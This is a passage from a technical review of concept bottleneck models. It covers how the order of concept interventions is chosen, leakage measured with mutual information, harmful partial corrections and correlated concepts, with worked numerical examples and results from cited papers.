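The order of corrections can greatly affect how many are needed, and the best policy on one dataset may not be the best on another. In Shin and colleagues' 2023 experiments on CUB, halving the task error took 43 corrections when choosing concepts at random and 12 when choosing them by uncertainty, measured as entropy. On SkinCon, choosing by expected change did best, though its advantage over random order was smaller. The entropy rule did worse than random when the researchers trained the two parts of the model sequentially or jointly. In synthetic data with classes clustered by similar concept values, it also did worse than random with one class per cluster, but with ten it beat every other rule that works without annotations.

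Chauhan and colleagues compared policies on CUB, OAI and CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays. The fixed greedy order beat random order on all three, and CooP beat the greedy order. An oracle called Skyline, which is given the correct task answer and picks the edit that most raises that answer's probability, did better still.

Some of CooP's advantage on CUB may depend on the editor being a program. For one photograph, the fixed order selected the bill shape and wing colour, which the encoder could largely infer from the picture. CooP selected the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. The program can look these up, but a birder with only the photograph might be unable to supply them. Any rule that favours uncertain concepts carries this risk, since details that are hard for the encoder to detect are often hard for people to see.

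Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues train a policy together with the model. The annotations and task answers are available during training, so the policy can learn to imitate Skyline's choices. The training loss also simulates sequences of edits and penalizes a wrong answer after T edits 1.1ᵀ times as heavily as one before any edits. The learned policy did at least as well as CooP and was up to about twice as fast. After many random edits, the new model was more accurate than an ordinary concept embedding model with edits chosen by Skyline. Much of the improvement therefore came from training the model to respond to edits, whatever their order. The researchers also detected more leakage in the new model than in the ordinary models, so a steep intervention curve does not rule out leakage.

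Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, ranked small combinations of concepts instead of single ones. They approximate the task predictor with a sum of shallow decision trees that take hard concept values. For each input, they find the branches that apply and rank them by how much their contributions vary across the possible answers. A branch involves at most three concepts, so one step on their curves can correct three values. Comparing these curves directly with single-concept curves is therefore misleading.

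On CUB, and on a variant whose backgrounds change between training and testing, the tree-based ranking found more useful corrections than a ranking based on linear weights. On news articles and restaurant reviews, the linear ranking did worse than random. The text result comes from a small set of misclassified examples that three PhD students annotated, so it is suggestive at most. In one review, the model predicted five stars instead of four because it relied heavily on "Customer Expectations", a concept absent from the text. The tree-based ranking picked out that concept, and one intervention corrected the rating.

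### The cost of asking

Ordering concepts at random or by uncertainty takes one pass through the encoder and one through the task predictor. For expected change and expected entropy drop, Shin and colleagues count 2k + 2 passes through the predictor, where k is the number of concepts, or 226 passes for the 112 concepts of CUB. With a linear predictor, the time this takes is negligible next to a person's time. It could matter with a very large predictor or very cheap annotators.

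Concepts can also differ in how much effort a person needs to check them. On CheXpert, Chauhan and colleagues consulted domain experts and assigned effort values of 1, 3 and 10 to findings that were very easy, moderately difficult and very difficult to annotate. CooP gained more accuracy per unit of effort when its score included these values.

Experts also make mistakes, and Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, build that possibility into the choice. Each concept predictor can output a value or defer to a person. A wrong value costs 1, and deferring costs λ, plus 1 if the person is wrong. Deferring therefore pays when

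P(model wrong) > P(person wrong) + λ.

With λ = 0.1, a concept that the model gets wrong 30% of the time is worth handing to someone who errs 15% of the time, but not to someone who errs 25% of the time. For one photograph of a sparrow, a model trained with this λ deferred five of its 112 concepts, including the underparts, which were partly behind grass. The answers it received corrected the species prediction, although some of them were wrong. Across CUB, however, letting the model defer concepts did not significantly change task accuracy when the simulated people were unreliable. The rule also ignores how much a concept affects the final prediction, because each concept has a separate loss.

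Another approach is to involve a person only when the final answer is uncertain. Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, let a model abstain and flag the important uncertain concepts for a person to confirm. In 2026, Skirzyński and colleagues tested this idea on images of completed Sudoku boards, where each concept is whether a row, column or block is valid. They scored a model by the share of boards it handled automatically, minus the average share of concepts a person had to check.

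With legible images and a target accuracy of 99%, checking up to three concepts per deferred board raised this score for all four architectures, significantly for two. Checking every concept raised it significantly further for only one. In the other three, 38% to 49% of the deferred boards remained uncertain even after every concept was checked. Checking such boards wastes a person's time if the task predictor cannot turn correct concepts into a confident answer.

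### Groups and batches

A policy can also choose whole groups of concepts, such as all the wing colours. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still does this. On CUB, which has 28 groups, the uncertainty rule halved the error after editing seven groups instead of 11, a much smaller reduction than with single attributes.

Shin and colleagues score a group by averaging its members' scores, and they suspect that this loses information. Suppose a wing-colour group has one attribute with a predicted probability of 0.5 and nine at 0.02. Its mean entropy is 0.16, even though the prediction for one colour is as uncertain as possible. A group of two attributes, each at 0.1, has a mean entropy of 0.33 and would be edited first.

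Correcting attributes in groups was generally less effective than correcting the same number individually, perhaps because several attributes of one body part give the predictor less information than attributes of different parts. Group edits also make it harder to test a particular label. If setting 15 colour attributes at once fixes the answer, the "black" unit may account for all of the improvement or none of it. Individual edits can distinguish these cases but may leave contradictory colours in place, so both kinds are worth trying.

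Shin and colleagues distinguish single intervention, which gives every input the same number of edits, from batch intervention, which lets all inputs share a fixed total. Batch intervention was more effective for almost every rule because it can concentrate edits on the hard cases. This is a drawback when testing whether concepts mean their labels. If a model confidently identifies crows from the wrong cue, its crow photographs would look like easy cases and receive few edits.

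### Why a good order for accuracy is a bad order for testing

Policies built for accuracy favour the edits most likely to help, so the average gain from their edits overstates what a typical correct edit would do. With the uncertainty rule on CUB, correcting 12 of the 112 attributes on each photograph halved the error.

*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes this logic further by ordering concepts so that each is informative about the answer and overlaps little with those before it. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model reached near-perfect accuracy after three interventions. The paper calls the remaining 37 concepts effectively redundant and recommends "lazy verification". That may be sensible for someone who wants accurate answers, but the experiment provides no evidence about whether those 37 concepts match their labels.

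Editing them later would not help much, because the answer has usually settled by then. Once the crow's wings and belly have their correct values, the predicted probability of "crow" is 98.0%, and correcting "hooked beak" raises it only to 98.2%. A "hooked beak" unit that actually responded to telephone wires would produce almost the same curve.

Each policy also has blind spots of its own:

| Policy | What it tends to hide |
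|---|---|
| Random order | Failures on rare concepts, which seldom receive an edit to "present" |
| Fixed order from validation data | Concepts whose correct values make answers worse, since these rank last |
| Uncertainty | Confident mistakes, such as a high "black wings" value caused by a dark background |
| Contribution | Concepts wrongly predicted as absent, and concepts with little weight |
| Expected change | Concepts that the task predictor ignores |
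| Expected entropy drop | Mistakes behind a confident answer, and edits that should make the model less sure |
| Largest error | Concepts that the encoder gets right but the task predictor misuses |
| Skyline, or a policy trained to imitate it | Concepts that the predictor uses backwards, since correcting them lowers the right answer's probability |
| Deferral to experts | Concepts that the model predicts accurately or the expert does not know |

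Even a random order rarely sets rare concepts to "present". An attribute that holds for 10 of the 200 species in CUB applies to about 290 of the 5,794 test photographs. If a random policy edits five of the 112 attributes on each photograph, it will set this one to "present" only about 13 times. Chauhan and colleagues found that some corrections lowered accuracy, especially under Skyline, which they attributed partly to the model having seen too few examples of some rare concepts. A policy that makes the most helpful edits first will reach such concepts last, if at all.

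The choice of test images can also inflate a model's results. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses text captions as the bottleneck and tests interventions on images from the 20 classes with the most errors. For each image, the researchers add the top-ranked concept of the true class to the caption. On a set of flower images, this raised accuracy from 60.6% to 72.8%. But choosing that concept requires knowing the true class, and adding it gives the classifier a strong hint about the class whether or not the concept is visible in the image.

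*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests only misclassified images, so it cannot show how often the same edits would break correct answers. One of its policies weakens the concept that contributes most to the wrong answer. With a linear predictor, this edit must lower the wrong answer's score, whatever the concept means. The paper's random-selection control and its policy of weakening only concepts annotated as absent are more informative comparisons.

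The main reason to limit the number of edits no longer applies when a program makes them. Setting every CUB attribute to both 0 and 1 on every test photograph takes about 1.3 million evaluations of the task predictor, which is very little computation for a linear layer. If the full set takes too long, the tester can draw a sample without looking at the model's scores. Each concept should get the same number of edits, divided evenly between inputs where it is present and inputs where it is absent, and the sample should include inputs that the model already classifies correctly. Each edit should start from the original predictions, so that earlier corrections do not mask its effect. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* avoids ranking by raising every concept annotated as present at once, so the result cannot be traced to any one of them.

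Tarek, Saber and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *TRACE*, with a model that assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment. They moved each of 18 concepts from a low value to a high one and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Three concepts, all absolute changes in tumour size, had no effect. The expected-change rule would have ranked these three last. Tarek and colleagues conclude that the model learned to rely on percentage changes instead. An effect of exactly zero might also mean that the values never reach the predictor, which is worth checking in the code.

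A concept's label can matter even when the concept rarely affects the answer. Someone who cares only about accuracy can mostly ignore the label in that case, but users may also read the concept values as an explanation, and a concept with a small average effect can still decide particular cases. For example, an attribute found in only 10 species might be the one that separates two similar sparrows. An intervention curve is therefore much easier to interpret when it is reported with the number of edits each concept received, with edits to "present" and "absent" counted separately.

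## When correct edits fail because concepts carry extra information

Entering a true concept value sometimes makes a model's answer worse. Suppose a model tells crows from grackles using a single concept, "black wings". Both species have black wings, but the encoder outputs 0.95 for crows and 0.75 for grackles, perhaps because of the sheen on a grackle's feathers. The task predictor answers "crow" whenever the value is above 0.85. On a test set with equal numbers of each species, the model gets every concept and every answer right. A birder then confirms that each bird has black wings and enters 1. Because 1 is above 0.85, the model now answers "crow" for every bird, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

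The predictor relied entirely on the difference between 0.95 and 0.75, which the edits removed. Entering another number would not have helped. If the birder enters 0.8, for example, the predictor labels every bird a grackle. Since the true value is the same for all the birds, no model could get more than 50% accuracy from it, and the other 50 points came from leakage. Something similar probably happened in the joint knee model with λ = 0.01, which got worse when Koh and colleagues corrected its concepts.

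### Leakage in bits

Mutual information, I(A; B), is the average amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. With equal numbers of crows and grackles, there is one bit of uncertainty about the species. The true value of "black wings" removes none of it, so I(c; y) = 0. The predicted value removes all of it, so I(ĉ; y) = 1 bit. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage by comparisons like this:

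- Concepts-task leakage: a predicted concept is more informative about the answer than the true concept is, so I(ĉⱼ; y) > I(cⱼ; y).
- Interconcept leakage: two predicted concepts are more informative about each other than the true ones are, so I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ).

They illustrate leakage between concepts with the grade of a tumour (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) and its stage (how far the cancer has spread). The two correlate, but doctors define and assess them separately. If the predicted grade also contains information about the stage, a doctor who corrects the grade removes some of the model's information about the stage. The overlap can also help a model, because one concept's value can compensate for a poor prediction of another. Parisini and colleagues find that leakage about the task is usually the larger problem.

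These comparisons can miss leakage when the encoder makes mistakes. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) = I(ĉ; y | c) − I(c; y | ĉ).

The first term on the right is the information the predicted value adds about the answer once the true value is known. The second is the information about the answer that the encoder loses by predicting the concept imperfectly. A model that leaks 0.3 bits and loses 0.3 bits would therefore appear to have no leakage.

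### Concepts that never occur, and one that is missing

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage also occurs without joint training, even when the encoder learns nothing about the task. Their training and test data were images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, with no 4s or 5s. The model's only concepts were "is 4" and "is 5", so both annotations were 0 for every image. They trained the encoder on these concepts alone, froze it, and then trained a predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using the encoder's outputs. The annotations allow an accuracy of only 50%, but the model reached 69%.

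An encoder's probability for "is 4" depends on how far an image lies from its boundary between 4s and other digits. Images at different distances get different probabilities, even if all of them are close to zero. The "is 4" output correlates at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone can tell odd from even 86% of the time. A full intervention on this model would enter the same two zeros for every image, so the model would give every image the same answer and its accuracy would fall to 50%.

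This can happen even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues also made up concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of pixel values and labeling each image by the side it fell on. The task was again to tell odd from even, this time with the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from annotations | Accuracy from soft predictions |
|---|---|---|
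| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The soft predictions did better than the annotations throughout, which is leakage. The annotations also did better as the number of concepts grew, even though they were hard values with no meaning. Rounding can therefore stop a concept's value from carrying more information than its annotation, but a set of hard values can predict the answer well even if none of their labels makes sense.

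The amount of leakage depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. In another synthetic task, where the annotations gave an accuracy of 74.5%, a sequentially trained model reached 95.9% with unbounded concept scores and 89.5% when a sigmoid restricted the scores to between 0 and 1.

Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage gets worse when the concept list lacks a concept that the task needs. Each of their examples had three independent random numbers, and the task was to predict whether at least two were positive. The model received seven features computed from the numbers, but its concepts covered the signs of only two of them. A network trained on the true values of those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) This is the best possible result from those two concepts,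 because their signs agree and determine the answer only half the time, and otherwise the answer depends on the third number. A jointly trained bottleneck model with the same two concepts reached 0.999.

The information about the third number had to pass through the two concept values. Either value could predict the third number's sign with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 if there were no leakage. Adding an unlabeled unit to hold the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the unit did not represent that concept consistently.

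The bottleneck model classified more than 90% of examples correctly. After a full intervention, its only inputs would be the two true signs, and no predictor can exceed 75% accuracy on average with those. Correcting every concept would therefore lower the model's accuracy by at least 15 percentage points, however well it had learned the two concepts.

### One concept per knee

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same pattern in the knee x-rays of the Osteoarthritis Initiative. They trained models with one of the ten concepts at a time and compared each with a predictor that received the concept's true value. If the bottleneck works, a model that predicts the concept from an x-ray should do about as well as one given its true value. The table shows the error (RMSE) in grade points for four of the ten concepts and all ten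 together.

| Model | Concept 1 | Concept 3 | Concept 6 | Concept 10 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True value | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint models did almost as well with one concept as with ten, whichever concept it was. The true value of concept 10 is among the least informative of the ten, yet concept 10 produced the best joint model. Its unit must have contained a good deal of information about overall disease severity. Correcting that unit would leave the predictor with only the true value, so the error would rise from 0.44 to around 0.80 or more.

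Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only scheme that makes a model both interpretable and open to intervention. Sequential and independent training, which both train the encoder without task labels, came much closer than joint training to the errors obtained with the true concept values. (The caption of their figure on interventions swaps the schemes.)

The bottom row of their table also shows a full intervention on the independent models, since it uses the same predictor with true values in place of predicted ones. With all ten concepts, correct values cut the error from 0.44 to 0.16. With a single concept, they increased the error in six cases out of ten and reduced it in two. The largest increase was for concept 6, from 0.65 to 0.70. So even an independently trained model can get slightly worse when a user corrects it. If the model predicts 1.6 for a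 bone spur that the radiologist graded 2, the spur may be borderline or the radiologist may have misread the x-ray, and in either case replacing 1.6 with 2 discards useful information.

### Measuring and removing what is left over

To show how leakage develops, Parisini and colleagues trained three models on a task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is "yes" if either concept is present. One model used hard values and independent training, and the other two used soft values and joint training, with a concept weight of λ = 1 or λ = 0.01. In the hard model, the predicted values of the first concept closely followed its annotations. At λ = 1, the predicted values also varied with the other concept and with the answer, although concept accuracy was essentially the same as in the hard model. At λ = 0.01, the predicted values resembled the answer more than the concept. When the researchers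 replaced predicted concept values with true ones, the hard model's accuracy rose with every edit, and the models with more leakage did worse.

Parisini and colleagues turned their two comparisons into a concepts-task leakage (CTL) score and an interconcept leakage (ICL) score, and report that both strongly predict how models behave under intervention. They also consider these scores more reliable than an earlier measure, the oracle impurity score, which requires training a separate small network for each ordered pair of concepts to see how well the value of one predicts the annotation of the other. CUB has 112 concepts, so it needs 12,432 networks. The oracle impurity score also varies a lot between runs, is fairly high even for hard models, and doesn't measure leakage about the task.

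Almudévar and colleagues measure leakage by withholding attributes. They gave a model some of a dataset's attributes as concepts and held back others. One classifier then predicted each held-back attribute N from the true concepts C, and another predicted it from C together with the model's concept layer Z. The leftover information is the share of the uncertainty about N that Z removes:

[H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)] / H(N).

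They used this measure to test their minimal concept bottleneck models. Any extra information in a concept's value moves the value away from the training penalty's two fixed targets, so training tends to remove that information. The table compares ordinary models with minimal ones at the strongest penalty. MPI3D and Shapes3D are datasets of object images in which every factor, such as colour or position, is known.

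| Dataset | Leftover information, ordinary | Leftover information, minimal | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On MPI3D and Shapes3D, the penalty removed all the leftover information and most of the accuracy. The named concepts carry little information about the object's shape, which the model has to predict, so the near-perfect scores of the ordinary models came mainly from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues therefore don't count the lower accuracy as a fault. People who need accurate answers may disagree, and Espinosa Zarlenga defends some kinds of leakage. On CUB, a medium penalty cut the leftover information from 3.8% to 2.8% and lowered accuracy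 by only 0.2 percentage points.

An ordinary network with no concept training also scored 3.8% on CUB, so the low figures there do not show that the concepts carry almost no extra information. The true values of the chosen concepts probably already determine most of the held-back attributes, which leaves little for any model to add. Anyone using this measure should include an ordinary network for comparison.

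Ordinary models also retained information irrelevant to the task. On Shapes3D, their concept values reduced uncertainty about the scene's orientation by about a fifth, though orientation has no bearing on the shape. The penalty removed this information completely at every strength, presumably because keeping it did not improve accuracy.

When Almudévar and colleagues corrected a small or moderate share of the concepts, minimal models gained about the same accuracy at every penalty strength. A stronger penalty brought larger gains only when they corrected many concepts. Accuracy before any corrections was lower at the strongest penalty, so the weak and medium penalties gave the best results over most of the intervention curve.

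Reduced leakage does not easily explain these gains on CIFAR-10. The penalty barely changed the measured leftover information, yet the minimal models responded better to edits. The held-back attributes may not have captured the information the penalty removed, or the gain may have come from the values written in during the edits.

### What a failed edit proves

A predictor can mishandle a true value without any leakage, simply because it never saw exact 0s and 1s in training. Parisini and colleagues therefore go too far in holding that poor performance under intervention always indicates leakage, but they are right that good performance does not rule it out.

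Suppose a model distinguishes crows from gulls by two concepts, and its encoder is always correct. It outputs 0 or 1 for "black wings", but only 0.45 or 0.55 for "hooked beak". Each value corresponds to exactly one annotation, so there is no leakage of either kind. Let 95% of crows and 5% of gulls have black wings, and let 12% of crows and 88% of gulls have hooked beaks, with the two features varying independently within each species. Given equal numbers of both birds, a linear predictor trained on these values will learn a crow score of about

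6 × (black wings − 0.5) − 40 × (hooked beak − 0.5).

The weight of 40 is so large because the two beak values are only 0.1 apart. A bird with black wings and a hooked beak scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the model classifies it as a crow. If a user enters the true value of 1 for "hooked beak", the score becomes 3 − 20 = −17, and the model classifies the bird as a gull. After a full intervention, the beak value alone determines every classification, and accuracy falls from 95% to 88%, even though every edit was correct and there was no extra information to erase.

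Real encoders are not this simple, but the same thing can happen whenever a concept's predicted values cluster in a narrow range. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argue more generally that edits can give the predictor input combinations unlike those in its training data. They offer this as an explanation for some of the harm they observed, but did not test exact 0s and 1s separately.

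Intervention curves seldom show whether leakage or unfamiliar inputs caused a drop in accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports that soft joint models lost accuracy partway through a series of corrections, and attributes the dip to leakage. Leakage would explain it, because early edits erase useful information before later ones supply enough true values to make up for the loss. But partway through, the predictor also receives a mixture of soft predictions and exact values that did not occur in its training. The control that rounds predictions without correcting them doesn't separate the two causes either. In the crow-and-gull model, rounding 0.55 to 1 does as much damage as entering the annotation, so the drop that Skirzyński and colleagues took as a sign of leakage could have either cause.

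A more informative edit uses a typical value instead of an exact one. For "hooked beak", the typical value is the encoder's average output over training images annotated as having a hooked beak, or over those annotated as not having one. This edit still erases differences between images with the same annotation, but it gives the predictor a number typical of its training inputs. In the crow-and-gull model, the typical values are 0.55 and 0.45, so the edit changes nothing and accuracy stays at 95%. In the crow-and-grackle model, every bird gets 0.85, and accuracy still falls to 50%. If a failure disappears when typical values replace exact ones, unfamiliar numbers probably caused it.

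Independent training provides another check, which requires training only a new task predictor. Keep the encoder, and train a predictor of the same kind on the annotations. Let A₀ be the original model's accuracy without edits, A₁ its accuracy after a full intervention, and A₂ the new predictor's accuracy when it receives the annotations. The loss from editing then splits into two parts:

A₀ − A₁ = (A₀ − A₂) + (A₂ − A₁).

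| Model | A₀ | A₁ | A₂ | A₀ − A₂ | A₂ − A₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crows and grackles | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50 points | 0 points |
| Crows and gulls | 95% | 88% | 95% | 0 points | 7 points |

If A₀ is clearly higher than A₂, the predicted values contain useful information that the annotations lack. If A₀ is lower, there may still be leakage, because the encoder's ordinary mistakes also reduce A₀. Repeating the comparison on images for which the encoder got every concept right removes most of this problem.

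Parisini and colleagues call the other part, A₂ − A₁, the intervention score and use it as the benchmark for their leakage scores. It is misleading for these two models, since it is 0 for the one that leaks and 7 points for the one that doesn't. In practice it may still track leakage fairly well, because a predictor that learns to use leaked information will often give the concepts the wrong weights. On CUB, Margeloiu and colleagues compared the importance of each concept in their trained models with its importance in a predictor that uses true values. The agreement was low for joint training (R² = 0.24) and somewhat better for sequential training (0.47). A positive intervention score therefore shows that the predictor mishandles true values, and the tester needs the typical-value edit to find out why.

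Training the predictor on hard values removes both problems. Its inputs are always 0 or 1, so an exact 1 is familiar, and it cannot use the difference between 0.95 and 0.75. It may still learn from the encoder's mistakes if it trains on the encoder's predictions. If the encoder wrongly outputs 0 for the wings of most grackles, the predictor can learn to associate that 0 with grackles, and a user who corrects the mistake removes evidence for the right class. Independent training prevents this. When a model with hard values and independent training still gets worse after correct edits, the tester should look for unusual combinations of concepts or faulty annotations.

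However, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* found that hard models began with much lower accuracy than its soft models and improved slowly over the first few corrections, though they reached high accuracy once most concepts had their true values. A separately trained hard model also has its own encoder, so its good behaviour is not evidence about the concepts of a soft model already in use. To test those concepts, the tester has to keep the existing encoder, round its outputs and train only a new predictor.

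## When edits fail or mislead because concepts are correlated

Most birds with black wings also have black tails, and this correlation can undermine an edit even in a model with no leakage between concepts. The encoder may never learn to detect a black tail, because it can predict the tail's colour from the wings in nearly every photograph. Correcting "black wings" alone can also give the task predictor a combination, such as black wings and a white tail, that may be missing from its training data, so its prediction may be weak evidence about either concept.

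### One cue behind two labels

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) trained a concept encoder on CUB and then removed the bill from a photograph. The encoder still confidently predicted a black bill, a bill shorter than the head and an all-purpose bill shape. Two of the three predictions stayed confident even with the head removed. This test used a single photograph, but Sinha and Zhang describe a later study in which models still output values for concepts that a mask covered completely.

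Ordinary concept accuracy seldom reveals the problem. In CUB, yellow underparts usually occur with a yellow belly and a blue forehead with a blue crown, so an encoder that infers one from the other is nearly always right. Heidemann and colleagues therefore take each pair of concepts and split the test photographs into those where the two concepts agree (both present or both absent) and those where only one is present. An encoder that recognizes each concept separately should be about equally accurate on both sets. On CUB, the gap in accuracy was largest for pairs with a correlation close to 1 or −1. But the method needs photographs that break the pattern, and some datasets have hardly any. In a collection of German traffic signs, only 18 of 903 concept pairs had the necessary examples.

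Heidemann and colleagues controlled the correlation directly by generating images that each contained two to four 3D shapes. The six concepts were the presence or absence of each kind of shape. They trained encoders on images in which two of the shapes tended to appear together, then tested them on images without that correlation. When the pair was a torus and an icosphere (a faceted ball), accuracy for the torus stayed high at every correlation. Accuracy for the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at a lower correlation when there was less training data. The failure did not show up on a test set with the same correlation as the training data.

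The table shows what happened when two shapes always appeared together in training:

| Pair of shapes | Accuracy for the first | Accuracy for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cone and cube | 99.8% | 45.1% |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% |
| Cone and torus | 67.2% | 77.5% |

In the first two rows, the encoder learned one shape well and did no better than guessing on the other, as one would expect if it used the first shape to predict both. In the other two rows, it learned something about each shape but neither well. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that the encoder usually still learns cones and tori because their features are distinctive.

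The damage also spread to concepts outside the correlated pair. When cubes always appeared with cones, accuracy for cylinders fell to 80.7%, although cylinders were uncorrelated with both. Training a separate network for each shape raised cylinder accuracy by 18.3 percentage points but did not improve accuracy for cubes. Giving extra weight to training images that contained only one shape of the pair helped with the correlated shapes. At a correlation of 0.94, it raised accuracy for the icosphere, one of those shapes, from 71.9% to 80.6%. This method can't be used when the correlation is exactly 1, because no such images exist.

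Heidemann and colleagues studied only the encoder, which an edit bypasses. If the "icosphere" unit detects tori, entering the annotation for "icosphere" replaces the faulty value with a correct one, and the task predictor responds as it should. If the two concepts agree on every test image, even swapping their labels would not change any value that the oracle enters. Concept interventions therefore cannot detect a shared cue. An intervention curve might at most show an indirect sign, because concepts that share a cue tend to be wrong together, so correcting one leaves the other mistake in place.

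### Combinations the task predictor has never seen

A model might have two concepts, a for "black wings" and b for "black tail", and a crow score of 2a + 2b − 2. If glare in a photograph of a crow makes the encoder output 0 for both, the probability of a crow is 0.12. A birder who changes only the wing concept to 1 raises the probability to 0.50. Changing both to 1 would raise it to 0.88.

Now suppose that every crow in the training data had black wings and a black tail, and every gull had neither. The data then contains only two combinations, so many different predictors produce the same pair of scores. The table shows four of them, and the training data gives no reason to prefer any one. Many training methods tend to divide the weight evenly, as in the first row, because of how the methods work rather than because of anything about birds. The last column shows an edit to the wings that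 also sets the tail to 0.95, as the methods in the next part might do.

| Crow score | No edit | Wings corrected alone | Tail corrected alone | Wings corrected, tail set to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + 2b − 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 4a − 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 4b − 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 6a − 2b − 2 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.89 |

With the third predictor, correcting the wings concept has no effect. With the fourth, correcting the tail concept makes a wrong answer worse, even though the edit is accurate, the predictor takes hard values and no concept carries extra information. The effect of a single edit here depends on how training happened to divide the weight between two concepts that always agree.

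In CUB, a partly corrected list of concept values will often match none of the lists an independently trained predictor learned from. With one list per species, the predictor sees at most 200 of the 2¹¹² possible combinations in training.

Verghese and colleagues measured how often partial corrections do harm. They trained models on CUB to predict well after a full intervention, then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. On average, the loss rose above its unedited level at some point in 91.2% of these orders. The increases were small. Unfamiliar concept combinations are only one possible cause, because the models also had incomplete concept lists. Adding a training penalty for corrections that raise the loss reduced the 91.2% figure to 51.4%.

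### Carrying an edit over to related concepts

A birder who sees black wings usually expects a black tail too. An ordinary concept bottleneck model does not make this inference when a user corrects the wing color, so the user has to correct each related concept separately. Several methods use the first correction to update the related concepts.

All of them need to know which concepts go together, and a model's own representations can be a poor guide. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, extracted one vector per concept from trained models and checked whether related concepts had similar vectors. In one dataset of handwritten digits, each digit always had its own colour, so the nearest neighbour of "2" should have been the colour of the 2s. With vectors from concept embedding models, this held for only 87% of the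 concepts. With vectors that simply recorded which examples were annotated with each concept, it held for all of them. On CUB, the relationships found using the concept embedding vectors also varied noticeably between training runs.

Raman and colleagues then used the vectors to give each unedited concept the average of the values entered for its most similar edited concepts. With vectors built from the annotations, this improved accuracy on CUB when users had corrected between 20% and 80% of the concept groups. With vectors from trained models, it lowered accuracy by up to 10%, so carrying an edit over to the wrong concepts can be worse than not carrying it over.

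Concept realignment uses simulated edits to learn how concepts are related. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network that takes the partly corrected concept values and predicts better values for the rest, leaving the user's entries unchanged. During training, a program corrects concepts one after another, and the network learns to bring its output closer to the annotations at every step. The network can be added to a trained model without retraining that model.

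On CUB, where each edit covered a group of attributes, a sequentially trained model reached its maximum accuracy of 93.9% after about 16 edits with realignment and about 24 without. On AwA2, reaching 98% took 12 edits with realignment and 19 without. The realignment network is trained on a particular order of edits, and it worked less well when the order at test time was different. It also adjusts the concept values before any edits are made, so the effect of the edits should be measured against the starting accuracy with the network switched on.

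The autoregressive model is an earlier approach from Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). It predicts concepts in a fixed order, each from the image and all the concepts before it:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁).

If a model predicts concepts in order, with "black wings" before "black tail", a correction to the wings feeds directly into the prediction for the tail. A correction to the tail is harder to apply to the wings, because the model has already predicted them. It therefore samples many possible concept lists and gives more weight to those that fit the correction. In tests in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, this made the model take 15 times as long as an ordinary model at test time. It responded better to edits than an ordinary model with hard values, but matched the stochastic models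 only once users had corrected nearly all the concepts.

Stochastic models avoid the fixed order by predicting a joint normal distribution over all the concept logits, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Let S be the edited concepts, U the unedited ones and η′ the logits written in. After the edit, the unedited logits have the distribution

mean: μᵤ + Σᵤₛ Σₛₛ⁻¹ (η′ₛ − μₛ)

covariance: Σᵤᵤ − Σᵤₛ Σₛₛ⁻¹ Σₛᵤ.

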